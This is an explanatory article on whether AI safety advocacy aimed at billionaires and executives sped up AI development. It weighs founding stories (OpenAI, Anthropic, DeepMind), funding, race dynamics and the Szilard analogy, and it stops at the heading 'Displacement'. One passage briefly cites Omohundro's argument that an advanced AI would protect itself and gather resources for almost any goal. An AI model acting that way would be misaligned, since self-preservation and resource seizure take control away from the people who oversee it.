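# Whether AI safety outreach to wealthy donors and executives speeds up AI development

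## Background: AI risk, its early advocates and their wealthy supporters

Since the early 2000s, a small number of writers, philosophers and researchers have argued that advanced artificial intelligence could be catastrophic for humanity, and have tried to persuade particular wealthy donors, investors and executives of the danger and the need to act on it. Here, "AI safety outreach" refers to these efforts. Some of the people they reached, and some who became worried by other routes, went on to found, fund or lead the companies that now build the most capable AI systems, among them Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A number of people, many of them inside the AI safety movement, suspect that the warnings helped speed up the technology's development.

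### The causal question and its neighbours

Whether that suspicion is right is a question about cause and time. "Capabilities" means what AI systems can do, as distinct from how safe or controllable they are. Acceleration is the time by which a given level of capability arrives earlier than it would have without the act in question:

acceleration = (date of arrival without the outreach) − (date of arrival with the outreach)

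Measuring how much outreach sped up AI development requires comparing the date a capability arrived with the date it would have arrived without the outreach, grant or investment, which can only be estimated. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, for example. If another company would otherwise have released an equally capable chatbot in May 2023, the outreach sped up that capability by six months. If another company would have released one in November 2022 anyway, the acceleration is zero, even if OpenAI would never have existed without a conversation about AI risk. Tracing a company's origins to a warning about AI risk is therefore not enough to show that the warning sped up AI. The answer may also differ between capabilities. Outreach that brought chatbots forward by a year might not change the date of a harder system, if that system depends on chips or ideas that nobody had sped up.

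Grantmakers who worry about AI habitually judge a grant by comparing what happens with it to what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, illustrate this with an imaginary researcher, Alice. If ten other teams are working on the same problem, a grant to Alice may make little difference to her line of research. They report that people in the movement apply the same reasoning to the $30 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy granted to OpenAI. Critics say the grant contributed substantially to OpenAI's success and so sped up AI development. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised funds slightly earlier or from someone else. Their argument relies on displacement, in which one funder takes the place of another and the total raised hardly changes. The extent of displacement depends on how many other funders were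 ready to give at the time, and that number was different in 2010 and 2026.

Whether the outreach sped up AI development is a separate question from whether it was good on balance. Someone can approve of it while believing that it sped AI up by two years, because it also funded safety research or put careful people in charge of companies. Someone can also regret it as a waste of money if they believe it had no effect on the pace.

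Whether more outreach would be wise now is another separate question. Forbes (2009) reported that Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had donated more than $100,000 to the Singularity Institute, the first organisation in the field. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that put the proceeds of Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 at more than $80 billion. A gift that could redirect a tiny field in 2009 might matter little beside sums that large.

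### Why some people fear advanced AI, and why the date matters

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The fear is that such a system, or a more capable one, could do great harm if its makers stated its goal badly. The best-known illustration, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates to a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns everything within reach into paperclips, without any hostility to people, because its goal sets no limit. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued more generally that any sufficiently advanced AI will tend to protect itself and gather resources, since both help with almost any goal. If he is right, a very capable AI could cause a disaster because of an ordinary mistake by its designers, without any malice on their part.

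The earliest advocates thought that alignment, the task of giving AI systems goals that fit human values, was extremely difficult. They also thought AI progress would probably become very fast at some point. Campos and Schiff compare this expectation with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that went from playing the board game Go poorly to playing it better than the world's champions after a few dozen hours of training. In the worst case, people would have no chance to correct a mistake in an AI system's goals. This is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

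Critics consider these concerns speculative, and Campos and Schiff note that only a minority of people at the early institutes had a background in technical AI research. The idea has since become much more widely accepted. In 2023 the chief executives of the top AI companies and hundreds of professors signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures do not show that the danger is real, but whether outreach sped up AI development is a separate question that can be answered without settling that one.

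"Timelines" are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability, and to shorten timelines is to bring that date forward. For anyone who accepts that AI is dangerous, an earlier date is usually worse, because safety research, law and public understanding all take time to develop. If a certain kind of system would arrive in 2032 but people won't know how to control it until 2035, there is a three-year gap. An investment that brings the system forward to 2030 widens the gap to five years.

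Commercial incentives push in the same direction. Coefficient Giving (2025), the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, argued that the rewards for advancing capabilities are typically immediate and go to the companies at the frontier, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall on others. It described a "narrow window" for putting safeguards in place. A foundation has an interest in arguing that philanthropy is needed, but the incentive it describes is the same one that leads factories to pollute. Race dynamics, in which each developer moves faster or takes less care because it has rivals, strengthen that incentive. A new company can therefore shorten timelines both through its own work and by making its rivals hurry.

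Delaying AI by a year does not always give safety researchers another year of useful work, though. One school within AI safety, which Campos and Schiff associate with the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, wants to develop language models until they can automate safety research, which is impossible before those models exist. Delay can also create an overhang of unused computing power or ideas, which would let AI catch up quickly once work resumed. How much harm speeding up AI does therefore depends on when it happens and on what people would have done with the extra time.

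### The advocates and the funders

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. It first aimed to build a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. According to Campos and Schiff, it set out to hasten AGI and turned to the dangers only in 2005. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky's essays also led to LessWrong, a shared blog with a large following in Silicon Valley.

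Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark co-founded in 2014, has funded safety research and campaigned for restraint. The effective altruism movement took its name in 2011. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026), an essay hostile to the movement, quotes its definition of itself as using evidence and reason alongside compassion to find the most effective ways to help others. Many members of the movement concluded that reducing AI risk was one of those ways.

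Open Philanthropy made large grants based on that conclusion. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It became independent in June 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By Campos and Schiff's count, it had granted $330 million in the field by 2023, and 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* calls it the largest funder of AI safety work.

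The individual donors overlap with the investors and founders:

- Peter Thiel was the Singularity Institute's lead donor, and later the first investor in DeepMind. In 2006 the Institute's director, Tyler Emerson, told the author of Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* that Thiel had joined in partly because Yudkowsky's work impressed him. Emerson had every reason to think well of that work, but he wrote at the time, years before anyone was fighting over credit or blame.
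- Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to create Skype, has given to AI safety since the movement's early years and was an early investor in Anthropic. His grants, many of them for AI safety, reached $15–20 million in 2021, largely because the cryptocurrency he held had risen in price.
- Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 and co-founded OpenAI the same year. He started a rival company, xAI, in 2023 and then sued OpenAI for abandoning its non-profit mission. A jury found that he had sued too late, as SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reported, and the judge dismissed the claim.
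- Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main source of Coefficient Giving's money and another early investor in Anthropic. He told the New York Times in November 2026 that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that every company at the frontier should slow down.
- Sam Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose charitable fund entered AI safety in 2022. His team led a large investment round in Anthropic that year. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

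Not all of these people became interested in AI because of an advocate. Some seem to have come to it through reading, effective altruism or their own business. A person's worry about AI can be counted as an effect of outreach only if outreach produced or strengthened it.

### What advocates ask for, and what listeners conclude

A wealthy person who takes the warning seriously may be asked to give to safety research, support policy, invest in an AI company, or found one. All the resulting gifts and investments can be safety-motivated funding, which means money given or invested mainly to reduce the dangers of AI, whatever its actual effect. Their effects on AI capabilities are likely to differ widely.

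Money for safety research, such as Musk's $10 million, can end up advancing AI capabilities. Researchers who train in safety may take jobs building AI systems, and a technique that makes a system more obedient may also make it more useful to customers. People in the movement call these side effects "capabilities externalities". Campos and Schiff cite Lightcone Infrastructure, a central organisation in the movement, which closed a core programme because of serious doubts about whether its impact had been positive or negative.

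Supporters of AI policy work usually aim to restrain developers. In 2023, for example, Elon Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development. If this kind of support speeds up AI at all, it does so indirectly, such as through publicity.

An investment pays directly for computers and engineers, and the investor's motives do not change what the engineers build. The effect depends heavily on whether someone else would have bought the same shares at the same price. If so, the investor mainly changes who has a say in the company. Founding a company can have the largest effect, because it can add a competitor that would not otherwise have existed, and every other developer may then respond.

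Anyone who argues that AI could end humanity also implies that it could be the most powerful technology ever built, and some people who hear this will want to build it first, out of ambition or because they trust themselves more than their rivals. Bostrom calls the danger that a warning draws people towards the thing it warns about an "attention hazard". The early conferences created this risk. The organisers of the Singularity Summit at Stanford brought together people with opposing views of the Singularity, the hypothesised creation of superintelligence. In the press release that Yudkowsky (2006) circulated as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, the Stanford organiser Todd Davies observed that some people welcomed the Singularity and "work to hasten its arrival", while others thought it unlikely or dangerous.

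Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that the "doomer" canon, the literature on AI catastrophe, inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. The essay is about something else and mentions this only in passing, so it is weak evidence about Altman, though it suggests that the story has become familiar. If the story is true, OpenAI's founding was an effect of the warnings, whether or not anyone wanted it. The advocates' intentions affect how much they should be blamed, and perhaps how they should talk to billionaires in the future.

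### Dates, 2006 to 2026

Timelines Wiki gives most of the dates up to 2023, and MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists the speakers at each Summit.

- May 2006: The first Singularity Summit meets at Stanford, with Thiel as a moderator and Yudkowsky and Bostrom as speakers.
- October 2009: The Summit moves to New York and draws more than 800 people.
- 2010: Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, co-founders of DeepMind, speak at the Summit.
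- 2011: Tallinn speaks at the Summit for the first time.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*; the Future of Life Institute begins work.
- 2015: Musk, Altman and others found OpenAI; Thiel apparently makes his last donation in the field.
- 2016: Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area.
- 2017: Open Philanthropy grants $30 million to OpenAI.
- 2020: OpenAI unveils its language model GPT-3.
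- 2021: Former OpenAI staff, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, start Anthropic.
- November 2022: FTX collapses; OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 2023: The Future of Life Institute calls for a pause; Musk launches xAI; an attempt to remove Altman from OpenAI fails.
- 2024: Musk sues OpenAI.
- 2025: OpenAI restructures as a public benefit corporation; Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- May 2026: A federal judge dismisses Musk's suit.
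- November 2026: Anthropic lists its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a record according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

### Three views of this history

People who know these events well still disagree about them. Some think the outreach sped up AI development by giving founders a mission and early money when few others would. Others think AI would have come as fast without it, because the chips, research and commercial interest were already developing. A third group thinks engagement was worth whatever acceleration it caused, since the alternative was an industry run by people who did not worry about the risks at all. This last position is compatible with either view of whether the outreach sped up AI, which is one reason the camps often fail to address each other's arguments.

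Critics and defenders of the outreach disagree about what caused each company to be founded and whether a rival would have taken its place. They also disagree about how much time was lost, and a loss of a few months would justify a very different judgment from a loss of a decade. The case for engagement also depends on whether the worried funders and executives gained real influence over what the companies did, and critics doubt that they gained much. Investment is now so large that even someone who blames the early outreach for a great deal might expect the next donation or investment to make no difference to the pace of development.

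## The view that outreach sped AI up

People who think the outreach sped up AI development often start with who founded the AI companies. Transformer quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, as saying that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong. The comparison gives a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that outreach sped up AI development. A fascination with AI might have led the founders both to worry about it and to start companies. To show that outreach had this effect, people who hold this view have to explain how a warning changed what somebody did, and how that change made AI capabilities advance sooner.

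### Who holds it, and whom they blame

In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), henryaj, a blogger who joined effective altruism in about 2013, writes that many effective altruists who feared AI took key roles at the companies developing it, and that the movement may have ended up "helping build the very thing it was trying to control". The blogger concedes that all this might have happened anyway. The essay compares the movement to virologists, who were right that viruses can be extremely dangerous, but some of whom made viruses more dangerous in order to study them. That research may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic, in henryaj's view, though the pandemic's origin is still disputed.

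Yudkowsky judges OpenAI much more harshly. Markowitz quotes him in *Will AI save us or destroy us?* as saying that on the day OpenAI launched he "realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive". In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that the lives of the people involved amounted to their share in "the huge negative impact of OpenAI's launch, plus a rounding error". Readers tried to work out what he meant in a long LessWrong discussion, *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*. He was complaining that the launch had wrecked a "nascent spirit of cooperation" in AI.

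Yudkowsky blamed OpenAI's founders, not the people who had warned them. But his charge could also apply to those people, including Yudkowsky himself, who did more than almost anyone to spread the idea that AI was the most important problem in the world. If OpenAI's launch did as much damage as he claimed, even a small share of responsibility for it would outweigh most of what the AI safety movement has achieved.

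Other critics inside the movement blame Anthropic's founders. They say these researchers acted as moderate accelerationists, first by scaling up language models quickly at OpenAI and then by starting a competing company. Some of these critics guess that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

A broader version of the charge is about "capacity-building", the movement's name for drawing talented people into work on catastrophic risks. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, praises this work and says her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Opponents answer that capacity-building has probably done far more harm than good so far if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as one of its results, though they add that it isn't clear whether the three companies should count.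 The grantmaker accepts that such work can do harm, for instance by "empowering individuals who ultimately make the ecosystem worse", but thinks the benefits have been substantially larger.

Much of this criticism is about researchers and students, and only some of it is about wealthy donors and executives. Someone could believe that the movement sped up AI by training engineers, but that its conversations with billionaires made no difference.

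Outreach could have had the effect these critics describe in at least five ways. Two explain why a warning might lead someone to fund or found an AI company, and the other three explain why a company with such origins might bring capabilities forward. Each depends on several steps and fails if any of them does. If there are four steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, all four hold only about 41% of the time. But the critics would be right if just one of the first two and one of the other three held.

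### A warning can advertise a prize

An advocate warns a wealthy listener that AI could one day outthink every human being and be dangerous. The listener believes AI could become that powerful but doubts the danger, or thinks good engineers can handle it. The listener then funds AI work that nobody would otherwise have paid for.

Bostrom described the general problem in a 2011 paper on information hazards, meaning risks that arise when true information spreads. The danger can come from detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or from a bare idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard can arise even when everything relevant is already public, because a person who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from and doesn't know which would work best. If defenders talk constantly about viral weapons, they tell that person where to look.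 Bostrom also warned that secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices people hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

The point about searching also applies to the founders of AI companies, although Bostrom's examples involve enemies and the founders were not trying to hurt anyone. An investor in 2010 could have backed social networks, rockets, solar panels or many other things, and very few people took AGI seriously. Hearing from someone clever that AGI would matter more than all the rest narrowed the choice.

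Early advocates saw this danger and, according to Transformer, tried to work quietly because public or political attention might set off a race to superintelligence. Transformer argues that events proved them right, since Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller and partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Bostrom had named this kind of risk an "attention hazard" in 2011.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the listener would not otherwise have noticed AI. It is fairly plausible for 2006 or 2010, but much less so for 2015, when Google had already bought DeepMind and neural networks had clearly improved at recognising images. The New Statesman (2025) notes that Altman has publicly praised Yudkowsky, but Altman was also then running Y Combinator, a leading investor in start-ups, where his job involved following new technology.

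The evidence for this view also has a selection problem. The people who heard the warning and then built AI are easy to name, but nobody knows how many heard it and decided to stay out, because those people founded no AI companies. If warnings put off as many capable founders as they attracted, their net effect on the pace of AI development could be close to zero.

### Building it first

A listener who takes the danger completely seriously can still decide to build AI. They may believe that somebody will build it regardless, and that whoever builds it first will have the most control over how it turns out. Because they trust their own team more than the current leader, they conclude that the safest thing to do is to overtake the leader.

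Altman set out most of this argument in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces. He had considered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If no one could, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

Altman wrote this email before OpenAI existed, which makes it much better evidence than a recollection from years later. But Musk had been warning about AI in public since 2014, so Altman had good reason to describe a new project in terms that would appeal to him. The email shows that fear of Google's lead was a good argument to put to Musk, and is weaker evidence of what motivated Altman.

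That step in the argument is the most likely to be wrong. If Altman wanted to build AGI anyway, the warnings gave him a respectable reason and perhaps a donor, but not the goal. Musk's case supports the critics better, since he had less need of a new company and seems to have been truly alarmed.

The reasoning can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose four research teams are each willing to hold back if the others do. If each decides that it can't trust the other three to wait, all four will start building, and each can then cite the others as proof that AI was inevitable. The critics of Anthropic's founders think something like this happened at OpenAI, where safety-minded researchers argued that another company would soon scale up language models if they didn't. Some at OpenAI also argued that scaling early would shrink the overhang of unused computing power. The critics reply that buying chips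 encourages manufacturers to make more, so the overhang may not shrink by much.

People at the leading companies still fear AI while building it. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. Newport reports in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, responded by agreeing that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Newport found that answer more shocking than the resignation. Hubinger's answer does show that a person can sincerely hold this fear and keep working on frontier AI, which some outsiders find hard to believe.

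### Making rivals hurry

If a founder worried about AI risk starts a company, its impressive results or popular products can set off a race. Rivals who fear losing customers and staff spend more and test less, so capabilities arrive earlier, even at companies whose leaders never listened to warnings about that risk.

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's tweet described three ways OpenAI might have sped AI up. There were now two leading AGI companies instead of one, which made it harder to agree to go slowly. OpenAI had encouraged the belief that AI research should be available to everyone, so a company that wanted to keep a dangerous result secret would face more pressure to publish it. OpenAI had also published the methods behind its language models, including GPT-3, which showed other companies that they could make money from them. The commenter admitted that other companies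 would probably have appeared eventually, and that the methods would have come out too, but said "OpenAI made it happen faster."

Coordination quickly gets harder as the number of companies grows. If every pair has to reach an agreement, two companies need one agreement and five need ten.

The AI safety movement seems to keep adding competitors to the AI race. When Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left to start a new company in 2024, a commenter in *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc* described an apparent pattern in which an unhappy engineer leaves an AI company and starts one that claims to be safer, market forces take over, and the result is "another competitive player in the high stakes race". The commenter admitted to being an outsider, and Sutskever's company had only just started. But the description fits OpenAI, which its founders set up because they distrusted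 Google, and Anthropic, whose founders had come to distrust OpenAI.

The same worry applies to the race between countries. American companies often justify their speed by saying they need to stay ahead of China. After a Chinese lab released a cheap open model nearly as good as one of Anthropic's best, henryaj suggested that the American effort was just as likely to have started that race.

Several people in the LessWrong discussion doubted there had been much cooperation to wreck. One was sceptical that AI companies would have cooperated between 2015 and 2021 even without OpenAI. Another thought the race was already out of control and that nobody could name all the competitors. The same person asked why GPT-3 was a worse escalation than AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion Go player in 2016. A third argued that openness could calm a race, because a company that can see what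 its rivals are doing has less reason to panic. American and Russian arms treaties depended on inspections for a similar reason.

One objection to this view was that DeepMind, which had far more money than OpenAI, could have scaled up large language models faster if it had been the first to discover what they could do. The world would then have had less time between seeing what AGI might look like and having it. On this account, OpenAI brought the first warning signs forward without necessarily bringing AGI forward by the same amount.

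This argument depends on whether rivals were holding back before the newcomer arrived and whether they noticed it. Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but, as henryaj points out, it offered Claude only as a private preview. Few people could see it, so it didn't frighten many competitors. ChatGPT did, which makes the argument much stronger for OpenAI in 2022 than for Anthropic that year.

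### Recruits and respectability

A start-up that wants to build AGI needs unusually good researchers, and it has to persuade them to turn down Google. If it offers them the chance to save the world and has the support of people they already admire, it can recruit researchers whom salary alone would not attract, and better researchers make faster progress.

In 2023, VentureBeat collected examples of the effective altruism movement's links to AI companies. The journalist Karen Hao had reported in 2020 that many OpenAI employees subscribed to effective altruism, and the New York Times had reported that many of Anthropic's early hires were effective altruists. Altman, who later criticised the movement, had completed a course created by William MacAskill, one of its founders.

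There is also evidence that the movement's programmes change careers. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, some of them at AI companies. When asked to name the four biggest influences on their careers, without prompting, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. A quarter named a university group and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing. She warns that the sample was haphazard, and that people may have thought of her foundation's grantees because the foundation was asking. Even so, the figures make it hard to argue that the movement's recruiting had no effect on where people worked.

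The survey can't establish that these people made AI more capable, which is the doubtful step in the argument. Most of those she describes as working at AI companies do safety research. Gabriel Wu, for example, came through a student group at Harvard and joined OpenAI's alignment team. Defenders of the programmes can best reply that training expands the safety workforce by a larger proportion than the capabilities workforce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 people work on capabilities and 2,000 on safety, and that a programme trains 1,000 more, half of whom go into each. The safety workforce grows by 25% and the capabilities workforce by only 2.5%, so the ratio of capabilities to safety workers falls from 10 to 1 to about 8 to 1.

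The reply is a good one if safety research needs to catch up with capabilities, but it doesn't show that the programme had no effect on the pace of AI development, because there are still 500 extra capabilities researchers. Averages can also mislead in a small field. A company's first ten employees may matter more than its next thousand, so a movement that supplied a few of those early employees could have a large effect while adding few people overall. Some supporters of capacity-building seem to accept that jobs at AI companies are a drawback. One, replying to the grantmaker's post, hoped that recent recruitment would produce few new employees for the AI companies and called this "a plus not a minus".

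When well-known safety researchers work at a company, other people may assume that someone is managing the danger. Critics of Anthropic's founders think this reassurance did real damage. They say that if a company with no interest in safety had scaled up language models as quickly, the AI safety movement would have recognised it as reckless and opposed it.

### Safety methods that improve the product

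A method that makes a model more obedient can also make the model easier to sell, and its developer can then spend the extra revenue on a more powerful model.

In henryaj's view, people close to the movement did two pieces of work that were essential for building the technology they feared. They used human feedback to train models to be helpful, and they researched scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve as it gets bigger and so make it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one.

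The second example, a scaling law, could speed up AI in a slightly different way. Even if nobody sells anything, it is enough for researchers to publish the law and for an executive to believe it. The researchers could still have been motivated by safety, since knowing what future models will be able to do helps people prepare for them.

The weakest step in both cases is the assumption that no one else would have done the work soon. Every AI company wants its products to follow instructions, and every company that buys computers wants to know what it will get for the money. Commercial staff might therefore have made the same discoveries shortly after safety-motivated staff did. This mechanism could account for years of acceleration only if commercial staff would have taken years longer, which would be surprising given these incentives.

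### Leo Szilard's two plans

The physicist Leo Szilard is the usual precedent for a person who sees a danger early and then helps to create it. In 1933 he realised that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous amounts of energy. He applied for a patent the following year, and at first he tried to keep the idea secret by assigning the patent to the British Admiralty and urging colleagues not to publish related work. After chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms could split, he asked physicists in New York and Paris to hold back their results, but the Paris group published in spring 1939.

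Szilard then changed his approach. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and he feared that German scientists were working on an atomic bomb. He drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible and suggesting that the government support American research. Albert Einstein signed it on 2 August 1939. Roosevelt set up a committee. The United States tested the first atomic bomb six years later.

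Much of this story fits AI. Szilard first hid a dangerous idea, then promoted it because he feared that someone worse would get there first. He needed a famous supporter to get a hearing, much as a start-up needs respected backers. Secrecy failed because it took only one group to break it. The rival he feared was also further behind than he thought. In 1942 the German army gave up on building a bomb during the war, but the Allies didn't find this out until late 1944.

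Even here, the size of the effect is uncertain. Roosevelt's committee moved slowly, and the American project became large only after a British report in 1941 concluded that a bomb was feasible. The United States might have built one at about the same time without Szilard's letter. The cause of the atomic bomb is still open to argument after 80 years, so a clear answer about OpenAI is unlikely.

The comparison fails because the rivals were so different. Szilard feared a dictatorship on the edge of war that had excellent physicists and a supply of uranium. Altman's email was about Google, an American company that had to obey the same laws as OpenAI. As henryaj observes, it also isn't obvious that anyone else was spending millions of dollars on training language models, or wanted to. Szilard tried secrecy for years before giving up on it, and henryaj suggests that the AI safety movement should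 have tried it too. According to Transformer, some early advocates did try to avoid attention, but one bestselling book undid much of that effort.

The funding was also different. Szilard's letter helped to start a single bomb project, which the American government paid for, kept secret and could have stopped by order. The government had no need to sell anything. Private investors expect a return, so an AI company has to release products, attract attention and raise more money, and it cannot stop its competitors. An appeal to wealthy individuals is therefore more likely than an appeal to a government to produce several competing projects.

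### A different worry about timing

By 2023 the movement had begun campaigning openly. Within a few months it had won over prominent scientists, chief executives and politicians, and some members wondered whether the campaign had succeeded too early. Their main fear was that if dangerous AI was still 20 or 30 years away, the public would remember 2023 as a false alarm, and politicians who had looked foolish once would refuse to act when the danger became real. They were less worried about speeding AI up.

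To guard against this, they suggested admitting openly that nobody knew the dates, and working with researchers who cared more about AI's present harms. Others thought the fear was exaggerated, because AI would keep producing impressive and disruptive results, so no one could dismiss it. So far the second group looks closer to the truth. Still, a warning can do harm even when it leaves the pace of AI unchanged, since advocates may get only one or two chances to be believed.

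### Timnit Gebru's objection

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, one of effective altruism's harshest critics, faults the movement for fuelling a race towards AGI, though she never shared its fear that AGI will exterminate humanity. She helped lead Google's research on AI ethics until she lost her job in a dispute over a paper about the dangers of ever larger language models. In a 2022 article for Wired, quoted by VentureBeat, she named Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried among the billionaires who had funded the movement and its work on existential risk. Their money, she wrote, had shaped AI research "in ways that harm people in marginalized groups" while claiming to work towards a utopia.

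Other researchers made related complaints to VentureBeat. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University said that too many people in Silicon Valley had a "savior complex", and that talk of extinction distracted from the real benefits and problems of current AI. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology objected that people often reported existential threats as fact, which encouraged the belief that only dangers to civilisation matter.

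Gebru and the movement's internal critics agree that worried billionaires helped to create the race, but her agreement adds less to the case for acceleration than it might seem to. The passage in Wired is about what researchers chose to work on and who suffered for it. She doesn't estimate there how much sooner anything arrived, and much of what she objects to would be just as bad if the billionaires hadn't sped AI up at all. She also wouldn't accept the remedy that many people in the movement prefer, putting more careful people in charge of the leading companies, because she objects to a few people with money and influence deciding how the technology develops, however careful they are.

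## The view that AI would have come as fast without it

People who hold this view can accept much of the critics' history, including that fear of Google led to OpenAI and that distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic. But they think the outreach affected who built advanced AI and had little effect on when it was built, because other people with money and talent would have built much the same systems at about the same time.

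People who hold this view make three arguments. The first, overdetermination, is that so many forces were driving AI forward that removing one would have made little difference. The second, displacement, is that if an investor worried about AI safety had stayed away, an ordinary investor would have bought the same shares. The third, overhang, is that a slower stretch may follow progress that comes early, so AGI arrives on nearly the same date. Any of these can be false while the others are true. For example, a donation in 2010 might have had no substitute and still have changed little, because the work it paid for had to wait for better chips.

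### Overdetermination

On this view, the pace of AI development was overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Computing power was getting cheaper, the internet held vast amounts of text to train on, and a company whose software could do office work could make a great deal of money. Several large firms faced these pressures at once, whether or not anyone there had read Nick Bostrom's work on AI risk.

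The best evidence for this argument is about computing power. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), advances in the best language models came mainly from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. That amount grew nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements that all developers shared made each unit of compute 7.5 times as productive. That is about 12 doublings from compute and 3 from shared methods. Anyone with enough money can buy compute, so if compute drives most of the progress, it matters less who buys it.

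But the same study found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach a given capability. That is about six doublings, so the absence of one unusually efficient company could have delayed some capabilities. The figure is an extreme, and models from a single developer also varied a lot. A bigger problem for the argument is that people had to decide to buy the compute. We can't infer from the fact that compute made models better who else would have paid for it, or how soon.

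Some of the key ideas came from people with no apparent interest in AI safety. In the discussion under Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), one participant pointed out that ordinary researchers working on language at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Alec Radford then introduced generative pre-training, in which a model learns by predicting text, and this also had nothing to do with alignment. The Google example is stronger because Radford worked at OpenAI, which might not have existed without the warnings about AI risk.

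Altman gave an early version of the argument in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015. He thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop AI from being developed, and he treated this as a reason to start building it. In the same email, published in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI" and thought it could attract many of the top 50 or so people. This proposal fits poorly with the claim that a new project wouldn't affect the pace, since people usually set up a Manhattan Project to get something sooner. Still, hiring researchers away from Google might have slowed Google down.

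Even if Altman was right that nobody can stop AI, that is a much weaker claim than saying it would have come just as fast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts something like the first claim and rejects the second. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he urged companies and governments to slow it down, and thought that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still considered a halt "infeasible and undesirable", but admitted, though he had little to gain by it, that for a company like his, "being ahead also accelerates the field".

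Defenders can reply that the whole industry acting together might delay AI by a year or two, while one company's absence would delay it far less. *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an essay criticising people who avoid AI work for fear of speeding it up, similarly distinguishes government bans and agreements between companies from "individual withdrawal". It says individual withdrawal slows AI only a little and leaves the field to people who don't worry about the risks. That seems plausible, but the essay doesn't estimate the size of the slowdown.

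Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what companies can profit from. This challenges overdetermination less than it seems to, because a law that binds everyone could change the pace of AI development even if no single donor could. Karpf also agrees with defenders of overdetermination that new technology follows the money.

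Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a more damaging point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, which is that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence by racing towards it itself. If he is right, we can't work out how much one company sped up AI development by imagining it had never existed and assuming its rivals would have acted the same.

### Displacement

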